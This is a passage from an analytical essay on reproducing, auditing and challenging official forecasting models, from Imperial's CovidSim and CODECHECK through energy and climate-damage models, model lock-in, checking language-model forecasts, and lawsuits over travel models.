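Neil Ferguson's team had developed the program over more than 13 years from a model of pandemic flu, and it had grown to about 15,000 lines. The team did not publish the code with Report 9, but in April it released a cleaned-up version, CovidSim, on GitHub. In October, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) noted in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* that the original code was still unreleased.

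Programmers attacked CovidSim within weeks. In *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts* (Boland and Zolfagharifard, 2020), David Richards, co-founder of the software company WANdisco, said his industry would fire anyone who wrote such code. Communications of the ACM lists the main complaints: the code had few comments, its assumptions were not stated openly, and no one had peer-reviewed the report. David Davis, a member of parliament, spoke of "secret and potentially flawed calculations".

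Some of the criticism was careless. Richards and a colleague wrote that the model appeared to be based on Fortran, an old programming language, but the released code was mostly C. The game developer John Carmack, who helped clean up the code, did find bugs, mostly in parts of the program that normal runs never used.

The most serious charge was that CovidSim could give different results from the same starting point. Some variation is intended, because the program uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. But those numbers come from a formula that begins with a chosen number, called the seed, so two runs with the same seed and inputs should match exactly. If they don't, it is harder to tell whether a new result comes from a change in policy or a fault in the program.

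Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found such a mismatch in CovidSim, which can save its network of simulated people and places in a file and reuse it later. A run that reused the file gave quite different results from the run that had created it. One critic put the gap at around 80,000 deaths after 80 days. Holsti, a programmer who discussed the case in an online newsgroup, explained that this option changed how the program used its random-number generator, so the two runs drew different sequences of random numbers. The bug was real, but neither sequence was biased, so an error of this kind should not push deaths up or down on average.

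Two runs can be far apart in deaths on day 80 and still end with almost the same total, so a gap of 80,000 deaths is less alarming than it sounds. Rice and colleagues found that runs with different random numbers varied by about 5 percent in total deaths and about five days in the timing of the peak. If deaths double every three days, as cases may have done in early March, a shift of five days multiplies the toll on a given date by 2^(5/3), or about 3.2.

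### What the rerun settled

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, carried out the best-known check. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a scheme in which a volunteer runs the code behind a scientific paper and issues a certificate recording which results they reproduced. Nüst and Eglen (2021) report in *CODECHECK* that a check generally takes two to five hours, excluding computing time. The checker follows the authors' instructions and tells them about any problems, but does not fix the code or judge the method.

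CODECHECK (2020) published its certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. Eglen's results were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the new code. They differed from the numbers in Report 9, mostly by less than 5 percent. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the differences: the new code no longer varies between runs with the same seed, the population data were slightly different, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 used one.

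The last reason partly supports the critics, because a report that helped change national policy relied on a single run for each result. A 5 percent variation is far too small to affect the choice between mitigation and suppression, but readers in March had no way to know the variation was that small.

The certificate refutes the Sunday Telegraph's statement that the results were "impossible to replicate", but according to the University of Cambridge, Eglen did not review the epidemiology. Eglen also ran the new code, not the original. Still, a bug with a large effect in the original would probably have made the two sets of results differ by more than 5 percent, unless the new version contained the same bug.

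Rice and colleagues, physicists at Edinburgh, also reproduced the main results, but they studied the inputs and outputs too. They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well with an input of about 3.5 people infected by each early case, instead of the 2.4 assumed in Report 9. By the simple formula 1 − 1/R, where R is that input, stopping growth takes a 58 percent cut in contacts at 2.4 and a 71 percent cut at 3.5. Rice and colleagues don't blame Imperial for the low value, because the better one was not available in early March. The low value probably mattered more than any bug the programmers found, and rerunning the code with the original inputs could not have revealed the problem.

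They also noticed that Report 9 said one set of measures included university closures, but the input file for those measures left them out. Anyone who reran the code with that file would have repeated the omission. They also pointed out a little-discussed result in Report 9's own tables. Adding school closures to some packages of temporary measures increased total deaths, because it led to a larger second wave that reached the elderly.

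Graeme Ackland, a member of the group, says in the University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis* that the seed bug was irrelevant. He also says that others deemed the team's work "not independent" because the team had corresponded with Imperial. That standard seems too strict. CODECHECK encourages authors and checkers to talk, since a missing instruction can stop a sound program from running. Independence depends more on who pays the checker and whether the checker is free to publish a bad result.

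*Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* argues that programs like CovidSim should meet public standards like those for car and aircraft software, and finds that CovidSim does not. Ferguson replied to such criticism that more careful engineering would have delayed the report. That is a good defence of what the team did in March 2020, but a weaker defence of what it did in the 13 years before. Michael Wooldridge, who judged the code ugly but not fundamentally flawed, proposed that countries build and openly test a national model before the next pandemic.

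Rerunning a model does little to test its assumptions, as another Imperial study shows. In June 2020, Eglen reproduced the main findings of Seth Flaxman's study of government measures in Europe (*CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*). Swedish researchers later argued in Nature that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions, according to Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*. Both findings can be right, because the rerun kept Flaxman's assumption that only government measures changed transmission.

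### Rebuilding a model from its description

The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) built another model that influenced British policy. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand for hospital* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) used it to project about 350,000 deaths in the UK without control measures. On 9 April, Eglen had reproduced the figures and tables of an earlier draft (*CODECHECK certificate 2020-008*, 2020), and the published paper cites this check as evidence that its results are reproducible.

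Edmund Chattoe-Brown and colleagues wrote a new program from the published account of the LSHTM model, using a different technique. The original counts the people of each age at each stage of the disease, while the new program tracks individuals. To save computing time, the team simulated only Rutland, a county of about 40,000 people. This was still a fair test because the LSHTM model treats each county as a separate epidemic and adds up the results.

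The first comparison failed. In some runs of the LSHTM program no epidemic took off, which didn't happen in the new program. Chattoe-Brown's team traced the difference to a bug. Runs with control measures used a different schedule of first infections from the run without them, so a measure could seem to have prevented an epidemic that had never started. The LSHTM team already knew about the bug and planned to publish a correction. After Chattoe-Brown's team fixed it, the two programs agreed closely on cases, deaths and the timing of the peak, although the LSHTM program's results fell outside the new program's 95 percent range more often than they should have.

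Eglen's check may not have covered the faulty lines, because Chattoe-Brown's team downloaded the code seven weeks later. Even if it did, rerunning the code would only have reproduced the bug.

The rebuild was not fully independent of the original. The published description was not detailed enough, so the team had to consult the original code, and they reused many of its inputs, including how often people of different ages meet. Writing the new program exposed a hidden assumption that nobody in the LSHTM model travels to another county. Matching results from two programs that share this assumption would not show that it is correct. The assumption does little harm if the virus reaches every county at about the same time, as the model also assumes, but the dates of the first confirmed cases cast doubt on that.

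### Reviewing energy models

Review of this kind depends on volunteers, who may lose interest once a model is out of the news. The United States tried to make such review routine in the 1970s. After the 1973 oil embargo, the Federal Energy Administration built a large model of energy supply and demand for a report on energy independence. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) then examined the model. GAO's *Review of the 1974 Project Independence Evaluation System* (1976) called it innovative and acknowledged that its builders had worked under severe time pressure. The review also found serious problems, including in the estimates of oil and gas supply and of how energy use responds to prices.

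Others paid for expert review. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, sponsored a one-year assessment of two energy models, which the MIT Model Assessment Group describes in *Independent assessment of energy policy models*. Huntington, in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, reflects on the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford, where teams compare how their models respond to the same cases. Not everyone was hopeful, and one paper in early symposium proceedings published by NIST had a title that raised the question of whether validation was "a modern day snipe hunt", an American term for a fool's errand.

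Congress also required review by law. *Legislative Mandates for Energy Model Documentation and Access* (Mason, 1979) traces the history of its requirements that agencies document their energy models and let outsiders use them. When Congress created the Energy Information Administration (EIA), it wanted energy data and analysis that the energy department's policy staff could not influence. It also set up a Professional Audit Review Team, with members from GAO and other statistical and analytical agencies. According to GAO's *Performance Evaluation of the Energy Information Administration* (1993), the team's job was to check periodically that the EIA's work was independent, objective and professional.

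The team's reports show that a review office can be independent and still get little done. GAO's *Activities of the Energy Information Administration* (1980) found no reason to question the EIA's independence, but the agency's new validation office had listed its tasks without setting priorities. GAO's *Performance Evaluation* (1988) found that the EIA had cut its budget for quality-control contracts by a quarter and stretched a five-year cycle of quality checks to eight years. The agency also had no formal system to ensure that anyone acted on the results.

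However, the EIA had made substantial progress in documenting its models. *Model Evaluation at the Energy Information Administration* describes a programme in which outside experts regularly review models during development, and staff archive old versions so that others can replicate the results. Documentation improved while other checks slipped, perhaps because auditors can easily request and count documents.

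### Rail franchises and banks

Britain set up its system after an expensive mistake. In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the West Coast main line. Virgin, which held the franchise, challenged the decision in court. While preparing the defence, officials found errors in the department's calculations, and the department cancelled the award in October.

The errors concerned the sum that each bidder had to guarantee in case its revenue fell short. Officials calculated the sum with a model built for another purpose. Its results were in constant prices, which leave out inflation, but officials treated them as if they included it. At 2.5 percent inflation a year, £100 million in constant prices becomes £145 million after 15 years, so this mistake makes the guarantee too small. Rerunning the model would have reproduced the wrong sum, but a reviewer could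 have found the error by asking which prices the results were in.

Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed models across the government and reported in 2013 that departments relied on more than 500 "business-critical" ones. The Macpherson Review recommended that each have a named senior owner responsible for its quality. Under the *Aqua Book*, guidance that the Treasury published in 2015, different people commission, carry out and check an analysis, and it gets more checking if an error could do more damage. The checker can still be a colleague in the same department, so this is weaker than an outside audit, but it would probably have caught the inflation error.

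American bank regulators demanded more in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. They told banks to keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and compare the models' results with actual outcomes. They also asked for "effective challenge" from reviewers with the skill to find faults, an incentive to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. Even when a seller kept a product's code secret, the bank had to test the product for its own use and plan for the possibility that the seller would withdraw it.

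In April 2026 the American regulators replaced this guidance with a more flexible version that does not cover generative AI. The Bank of England's rules on model risk, in force since May 2024, make no such exception. The older American guidance on products whose workings are secret was written for banks, but it would work quite well for a health ministry that buys forecasts from an AI company.

### Does review make forecasts more accurate?

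Review finds errors, but that doesn't prove it makes forecasts more accurate. The best evidence that it does comes from American public transport. A city that wants a federal grant for a new rail or bus line must submit a forecast of passenger numbers to the Federal Transit Administration, whose staff review it. After the line opens, the city has to compare the forecast with the actual numbers. Carole Turley Voulgaris reported in 2019 that forecasts had become about 2 percent more accurate each year under federal review. If that means the typical error shrinks by 2 percent a year, it takes about 34 years to halve.

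Federal review may not be why forecasts became more accurate. Software and travel surveys improved over the same period, and would have done so without review. Later projects may also have been easier to forecast, if more of them extended existing lines whose passengers could already be counted. Finally, cities with implausible forecasts may have stopped applying for grants. That would be a benefit of review, but it would raise average accuracy without making any forecaster better.

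Comparing these forecasts with forecasts for lines that cities built without federal money would help separate the effect of federal review from that of better software, which was available for both. If the federally reviewed forecasts improved faster, scrutiny would be the more likely explanation, though some doubt would remain because cities choose whether to apply. Until someone makes that comparison, it is reasonable to think that federal review helped, but not to credit it with the whole 2 percent.

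### Audits of government algorithms

Some national auditors now check algorithms as well as accounts. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which has a legal right to see government records, reported on nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. The auditors examined who was responsible for each one, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. Only three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes are likely to occur.

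A volunteer with a copy of the code would have missed many of these faults, because the code does not show who is responsible for a system or who can log in to it. But the audit did not fully test accuracy. A public body could meet management and security requirements and still use a system that forecasts badly.

The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. When the Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems, only 5 percent of them in the register. The responsible bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The 2022 audit had exposed the problem, but most public bodies outside its sample evidently hadn't acted on it.

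Other governments rely more on duties that the body using the system must carry out itself.

| | Main duties | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Test the system before use, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards | Federal agencies, when AI output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety |
| United Kingdom | Publish a record of the tool, its data and its risks | Central government, when a tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public or deals with people directly |
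| European Union | Test accuracy, keep technical documents and logs, and register the system | Listed "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits |

The American duties come from a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, which gave agencies a year to comply. The European ones come from the AI Act and were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027.

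These rules mainly concern decisions about individuals, so they fit risk scores better than forecasts for a whole region. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover an American state that justified a new road with an AI traffic forecast. Road planning isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses either. A British department would probably have to publish a record describing its own tool, but no outsider would have to confirm the description. This gap is serious because a bad traffic forecast can waste far more money than a wrong decision about one person's benefit.

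### Checking a language model's forecast

AI-written forecasting code is no harder to check than other code. Outsiders can store it, run it and read it. Bracher and Funk could reanalyse Google's hospital forecasts because Google's team gave them the materials. A number that came directly from a commercial language model is much harder to check.

The first obstacle is that the company usually keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, on its own computers, so a reviewer can send questions to the model but can't keep a copy. Imperial could rebuild its program for others to test, but a health ministry can't do that for a supplier's model. When the company retires the model, nobody outside can rerun the forecast.

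The model can also change while the ministry is using it. Companies often sell access under a general name, then switch that name to a newer version or change the hidden instructions sent with each question. If a reviewer in June gets a different answer from the one the ministry got in March, the reviewer can't tell whether the ministry made a mistake or the supplier changed the system. The ministry can reduce this risk by asking for a dated version and recording its identifier with every forecast. If the system searches the web, the ministry also needs to save the pages it finds, since the same search may return different pages later.

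Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose each word partly at random. Turning off the randomness may not make the answers identical, because computers round numbers, and the order of a calculation can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, it rounds down both times and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A busy server may group calculations differently from one moment to the next. The tiny differences this causes can change one word of the model's reasoning, and that may change the rest of the answer. CovidSim had a related problem, so Imperial promises identical results only for a fixed number of "threads", the parts of a calculation that a computer runs side by side.

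A reviewer can deal with this variation by comparing averages, as epidemiologists do. Suppose the ministry asks a model 20 times for the chance that hospitals will run out of beds and gets an average of 12 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If a reviewer repeats the exercise with the same model, the two averages should differ by less than about 2.5 points 95 percent of the time. A reviewer who got an average of 18 percent would have good reason to suspect that something had changed. The ministry must keep all 20 answers for this to work, because nobody can tell from a single answer whether it was typical or whether an official repeated the question until the model gave a convenient one.

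Reviewers can't independently rebuild an AI model, because companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to repeat it, and few reviewers could afford to try. A ministry can instead ask another company's model the same question. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the two models probably learned from much of the same text and may share its errors, just as Chattoe-Brown's program shared the LSHTM model's closed county borders.

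Experts can still review the evidence and reasoning the system gives with its forecast, though these may not show how it produced the forecast. An audit could go further, but a national auditor's legal powers usually cover public bodies, not a software company in another country. The ministry would have to write access rights into the purchase contract, including the right to have an old version kept running for review. If the supplier refuses, the ministry could use an open-weight model, which it can store and rerun for as long as it likes. Such a model may be somewhat less accurate, so the ministry might reasonably prefer a closed one for a weekly forecast that is soon checked against hospital records. For a decision that courts or auditors may examine years later, being able to repeat the forecast is probably worth some loss of accuracy.

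## Model lock-in

Model lock-in occurs when a model stays in official use because replacing it is costly, whatever its merits. A ministry that can keep an old model running may use it for too long, even if staff know of a better one.

Long use alone doesn't show lock-in. Public bodies often agree on one model so that they can compare results, and this standardization is justified if they would choose the same model again today. Lock-in also differs from dependence on one vendor. An agency can depend on a company that keeps improving its product, or be stuck with an outdated model that anyone can download for free. "Carbon lock-in" is a separate concept, which describes how existing power stations, roads and suburbs make it expensive to stop burning fossil fuels.

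Several things can make a model costly to replace:

- A regulation names the method, so an agency needs a change in the rules before it can use another.
- The agency has already paid for data in the format the model needs and trained its staff to run it.
- Officials want to compare this year's results with earlier ones, and a new model breaks the series.
- The code is proprietary, so outsiders can't adapt it or find out why a rival model gives different results.
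- Other organizations have built their own work on the output and would have to redo it.

The need for comparable results can keep agencies on a worse model. Suppose an old model is worth $10 million to each of ten agencies and a new one is worth $13 million, but switching costs each agency $2 million. Each agency also gains $1 million for every other agency that uses the same model. If all ten keep the old model, each gets 10 + 9 = $19 million. If all ten switch, each gets 13 + 9 − 2 = $20 million. But an agency that switches alone gets only 13 − 2 = $11 million, so no agency wants to switch first.

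### A retracted estimate in the central banks' scenarios

A recent dispute over a damage function, the equation that turns warming into economic loss, shows how an official body can end up keeping a number after its source has been discredited. On 17 April 2024, Nature published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used past weather and regional economic growth to project that mid-century incomes would be 19 percent lower than without further climate change. For 2100, they projected a loss of about 62 percent if emissions stayed high, roughly three times earlier estimates. According to Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, one anonymous reviewer found the work "fairly convincing" but had "a hard time in believing the results", and later approved it.

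The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which now includes 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to examine climate risks. It added the new damage function in Phase V of its long-term scenarios, released in November 2024. NGFS (2024) reported that the projected loss of world output in 2050 had risen from 2–5 percent to 7–15 percent, depending on the scenario. The old function used only average temperature. The new one also included rainfall and temperature variability, and allowed a climate shock to reduce output for up to ten years. Most of the increase came from these lasting effects.

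On 6 August 2025, Nature published a critique, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025). It repeated the calculation, leaving out one country at a time. Only leaving out Uzbekistan changed the result much. The data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90 percent in 2000, which never happened.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to a currency conversion. For 1995 to 1999, the data used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. This apparently made Uzbek incomes look far too high until 2000, when the figures switched to another source. One small country could affect the result so much because such models are usually fitted by minimizing squared errors. A growth figure 90 percentage points off therefore counts as much as 324 figures that are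 each 5 points off (90²/5² = 324).

A week later, Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, argued in a second critique that the study understated its uncertainty. Regions in the same country tend to boom and slump together, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If 100 regions move together in ten groups of ten, they provide only as much information as ten independent regions, and the true margin of error is √10, or about 3.2, times the one calculated by treating all 100 as independent.

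Kotz and his co-authors responded the same month with a revised analysis. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a control for long-term economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart.

| Version | Income loss by mid-century | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 19% | 11–29% |
| Critics' recalculation without Uzbekistan | 6% | – |
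| Authors' revision | 17% | 6–31% |

On 22 August, NGFS told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results" and had not yet been peer reviewed. It left the scenarios in place. In November it published further guidance on using Phase V, including Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025), *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, which opened with a warning about the critiques.

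The authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025, acknowledging that the changes were too substantial for a correction (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2025, *Retraction Note*). The same day, NGFS (2025) kept its scenarios but asked users to bear the retraction in mind. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee and promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. On 23 October 2026, those scenarios were not among the latest entries in NGFS's list of publications. The deadline had not passed, but banks had by then spent more than ten months with scenarios that relied on a retracted study.

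### Was it reasonable to keep the estimate?

The NGFS has a fairly good defence. Most of the affected outputs concern damage from warming itself, and almost none of the results on carbon prices, energy and emissions use the damage function. By the authors' figures, the central estimate moved by less than two percentage points, well within the original range. The wider range matters more, because its lower end fell from 11 to 6 percent, but the NGFS had warned in 2024 that the projections were highly uncertain.

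EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that its own estimates, which use different data, agree with the study's in sign and order of magnitude. That is good evidence that warming will be costly, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 6 and 17 percent, because both are of roughly the same order.

The main difficulty is that the 17 percent figure comes from a changed method as well as corrected data. Solomon Hsiang, one of the critics, told the Daily Herald that scientists shouldn't redesign a study until it produces the result they prefer. This is somewhat harsh, because dropping growth figures that span two data sources is a natural response to this error, and PIK reports that the revised estimate is less sensitive to removing Uzbekistan. But the authors chose the new controls after seeing the critique, so outsiders have good reason to want another peer review.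 Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions with similar economies. The authors replied that correlations faded with distance.

The choice matters a great deal to users of the scenarios, because the new function had raised estimates of gradual climate damage by a factor of two to four. If removing the Uzbek data cuts the damage by two-thirds, as the critics found, it undoes most of that increase. The NGFS's phrase "limited impacts" was therefore accurate only if the authors' unreviewed revision was right. PIK also belongs to the group of institutes that builds the NGFS scenarios. That is a good reason for the new committee to be independent, though it doesn't show that anyone acted improperly.

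The NGFS could also have used the old function for a second official estimate as soon as the critiques appeared, since its 2024 overview already graphed losses under current policies with both the old and new functions. The old function was narrower, but users would have seen how much the estimated losses depended on the choice of function. Economists Peter Howard and Al McGartland argue in The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* that banks should draw on a pool of estimates. The retracted study was one of 38 in their own analysis, which still gives a loss of 7 percent of output at 3 degrees of warming when that study is excluded. The NGFS already publishes energy and emissions results from three integrated assessment models (IAMs), but its Phase V estimates of gradual damage relied on one study.

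Replacing the function everywhere would have been much more work because, according to Ju and colleagues, it affects one of the IAMs, many results from a separate model of national economies, and the estimates for individual countries. Updates to other parts of this chain also lag. Researchers improved the drought and heat indicators in 2025, but the NGFS did not rerun the economic model with them.

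This was probably a mild case of lock-in. A release schedule and a long chain of calculations held the NGFS back. It had replaced its damage function only a year earlier, so it wasn't attached to a particular equation.

How much harm the delay did is unclear. Lloyds, NatWest and HSBC have acknowledged using NGFS analysis, according to IBTimes UK's *British Banks Criticised Over Use of Exaggerated Net Zero Study*, but that alone doesn't show that the damage estimate changed a lending decision. The official stress tests listed in Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, including the Bank of England's and the European Central Bank's, used earlier phases. An overestimate in a stress test mostly makes banks more cautious, but in a lending decision it could lead a bank to deny credit to a sound borrower in a hot country.

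The critics could find the error because they had access to the data. The public archive *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025) contains the files needed to repeat the work. If the damage model had been proprietary, nobody outside the company that owned it could have tested it by removing one country at a time, and the estimate might still be in use without any warning.

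### Two models that have lasted longer

The four-step travel model has kept the same basic structure for more than half a century, partly because of regulation. Since 1997, American air-quality rules have required large cities with serious smog to estimate traffic emissions with a travel model that represents the road network. The rules also require the travel times used to distribute trips to agree reasonably well with those from the final route assignment.

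Naming a method in a rule can do some good. The second requirement demands the feedback, and a model without it misses most induced traffic. The rules also allow activity-based models, so they can't fully explain why regions still use the older ones. Cost and habit are probably bigger reasons. A region that changes its model has to retrain staff, check the new model against current traffic and explain to local politicians why the forecast for their road has changed.

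In Hoque's data, regional travel models did better than extrapolation from past counts. An agency that uses such a model to plan resurfacing may have no reason to replace it. The case for calling this lock-in is stronger when an agency uses its model to justify widening a highway, despite knowing that the model omits a response to the widening that could change the decision. Even then, the agency could check the model's result instead of replacing the model, as planners can do in minutes with California's induced travel calculator.

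The energy model PRIMES is harder for outsiders to check. Researchers at the National Technical University of Athens began developing it in the 1990s, and a company that grew out of their group now runs it. The European Commission has long used it to project Europe's energy use and estimate the effects of proposed targets. In a 2023 study of the politics of economic modelling in EU energy policy, Sarah Royston and colleagues examined the model's role.

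Several causes of lock-in apply to PRIMES. Its code is not public. It covers every member state in detail, and national experts comment on the figures for their own countries. A rival model would therefore need similar coverage before the Commission could use it in the same way. Governments also compare new projections with earlier ones from the same model.

Critics have still changed some of the assumptions in PRIMES. Energy-efficiency groups objected that it used a discount rate of 17.5 percent for households. At that rate, insulation that saves €130 a year for 30 years is worth €737, so a household would not pay €1,000 for it. At 12 percent, it is worth €1,047. A high rate may describe how households behave, since many pass up profitable insulation, but it poorly measures what insulation costs society. The Commission later adopted lower rates, but the critics still couldn't run the model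 to see what else affected the result.

### The case for a fixed official model

A fixed model makes results comparable. If a transport department uses one model for fifty proposed roads, the ranking reflects differences between the roads and any model error that affects some roads more than others. If each road had its own model, a road could rank first because its promoter hired an optimistic modeller.

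A fixed model also stops officials from trying several models and keeping the answer they want. Suppose a road would lose $50 million, and each model's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of $50 million. Any one model has a 16 percent chance of showing a gain. If officials can try five models with independent errors, the chance that at least one shows a gain is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58 percent. Real models share assumptions, so the increase would be smaller, but officials would still have an incentive to try several.

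This is a strong argument for choosing the model before anyone sees the result, but a weaker one for keeping the same model indefinitely. Officials can still get the answer they want from a fixed model by changing the inputs, such as expected population growth. A model that leaves out induced traffic will also overstate the time savings on every congested road, whereas the errors of several different models might partly cancel.

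An agency can keep most of the benefits of lock-in by fixing a model for a set period, say five years, and announcing in advance how it will choose the next one. It can run the old and new models together during the last year. If the old model predicts 50,000 vehicles a day on a road and the new one predicts 44,000, readers can see that the 12 percent drop comes from the change of model, and they can still use the series of past results. Regulations can allow for this by setting a performance standard instead of naming a method.

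An agency also needs a rule for emergencies. The NGFS could have decided in 2024 to add a second estimate if anyone showed that one country's data drove the result, rather than wait for a retraction.

### Buying an AI model

A public body that buys an AI system may lock itself in before the system makes any forecasts. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that officials buy machine-learning systems much as they buy other goods, and leave the vendor to make policy choices such as what to predict, which data to use and whether false alarms are worse than missed cases. The public has little say, because usually only a losing bidder can challenge the contract.

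Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a risk score that Wisconsin judges used in sentencing. When a defendant's challenge reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the federal government's lawyers wrote that it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever discussed the question. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 public agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how to measure success.

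An agency without such a record can't show that a replacement would be better, so it will tend to renew the contract. The evidence predates language models and mostly concerns risk scores, and governments have since demanded more documentation. In an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by ensuring that they can move their data elsewhere. But an agency could move its data to a new supplier and keep predicting the wrong thing, such as a patient's spending instead of need for care. To avoid that, it has to write down its own target and measure of success before it invites bids.

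Language models are in one respect easier to replace than travel models, because they take in text and return text, so a programmer can sometimes switch models by changing one line of code. The procedures built around the model are harder to change. Suppose a health ministry has learned that when its model gives a 15 percent chance of hospitals running out of beds, they run out about 10 percent of the time. The ministry wants to open an extra ward when the real risk reaches 10 percent, so it opens one when the model gives 15. If it switches to a model whose probabilities are accurate and keeps the old trigger, it will fail to open wards when the risk is between 10 and 15 percent. The ministry has to recheck the trigger, its prompts and its staff guidance with every new model, which is a reason to put off switching.

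Lock-in is a bigger problem when many agencies use the same few models. They may all make the same mistake, and they may also come to share prompts, triggers and guidance, which gives each agency less reason to switch models on its own. The central banks had a common body that could warn every user and promise a replacement, but forty health agencies with separate contracts for the same commercial model may have no one to do this.

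### Models that disappear too soon

An agency that uses AI forecasts may face the opposite of lock-in, because a supplier can withdraw a model before the model has a track record. If a model is on sale for 18 months, a health ministry can test it over only one or perhaps two winters.

The ministry can use part of the old model's track record to judge the new one if it runs both on the same questions before the old one becomes unavailable. If the old model gives an event probability p and the new one gives q, their squared errors can't differ by more than 2 × |p − q|, whether or not the event happens. So if the two forecasts differ by 2 percentage points on average, the models' Brier scores on those questions can't differ by more than 0.04. If the old model scores 0.15 on them, as it has in the past, the new one will score between 0.11 and 0.19. The ministry can calculate this limit without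 waiting for the outcomes. If the forecasts differ by 15 points on average, the limit is too wide to be useful, and the ministry has to score the new model's own forecasts against outcomes.

A vendor can't withdraw an open-weight model that the ministry has stored, but the model's built-in knowledge becomes outdated. After several years of preparing prompts and training staff, the ministry may be reluctant to give it up. It could instead use the best available commercial model for its main forecast and keep the stored model as a fixed comparison. If the ministry records forecasts from both every week, it will have an unbroken series from the stored model and find out fairly quickly if a new commercial release is worse.

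## Challenging a model in public and in court

Agencies that are locked into a model have little reason to look for its faults, so the pressure to change it often comes from outside. In contestation, people outside the body that runs a model challenge the model or its use through a channel that can change the decision. An audit is different because auditors usually have no stake in the outcome and their report may change nothing. A consultation is also different because officials can reject all the views they asked for. A person who appeals against a decision about their own benefit may win without anyone correcting the model, which can then produce the same mistake for the next applicant.

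The value of a channel depends on who may use it, what they may see and whether it can change the decision.

| Channel | Who may use it | What they may see | Can it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a Californian environmental review | Anyone | The report and its technical appendices | Only if the agency agrees, though it must reply |
| Lawsuit over the review | People and groups with a stake in the project | The agency's records on the project | Yes, a court can cancel the approval |
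| Individual appeal | The person affected | The reasons given, often without the formula | Yes, but only for that person |
| Constitutional or human-rights lawsuit | People affected and, in some countries, campaign groups | Whatever the court makes the government disclose | Yes, a court can stop the use of a system |

Opponents of a project in California can generally sue only over objections that someone raised during the comment period, so a letter that officials dismiss can later become the basis of a court case.

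### Early lawsuits over travel models

In 1989 two environmental groups, Citizens for a Better Environment and the Sierra Club, sued the state of California and several San Francisco Bay Area agencies for failing to carry out parts of the region's clean-air plan. Garrett and Wachs's *Transportation Planning on Trial* is a book about the case. The judge found that the agencies had broken commitments in the plan, and the dispute then turned to the travel model. The regional planning body had to show that its road projects would not worsen pollution, and its model predicted that wider roads would reduce emissions because cars pollute less in smoothly flowing traffic. The Sierra Club objected that the model left out the extra driving and development that the roads would bring.

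The lawsuit improved the model by leading the planners to add some of the missing responses. The judge accepted the revised method even though it still took the region's total growth as fixed, so the challengers lost their argument about growth.

A later lawsuit showed how hard it is to enforce a numerical target in a plan. The region had also promised to raise public transport ridership 15 percent above its 1982 level. According to TRANSDEF, a local campaign group, ridership had risen less than 1 percent by 2001, while the population had grown 30 percent. TRANSDEF sued and won in the trial court. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2004, ruling that the plan did not oblige the region to reach the target.

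Challengers did better in *Sierra Club, Illinois Chapter v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (1997), which concerned a tollway extension near Chicago. Officials had used the same forecast of population and jobs with and without the road. Suppose an area would have 100,000 households with a tollway and 80,000 without. Using 100,000 in both cases overstates the number of households without the road by a quarter, which makes the road look more necessary. The federal court found it implausible that the need for transport would be the same either way and rejected the environmental review.

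The officials had to redo their analysis. A document filed with the Illinois Pollution Control Board cites a new federal decision on the road in February 2002. The extension opened in 2007, after the lawsuit had delayed it by several years.

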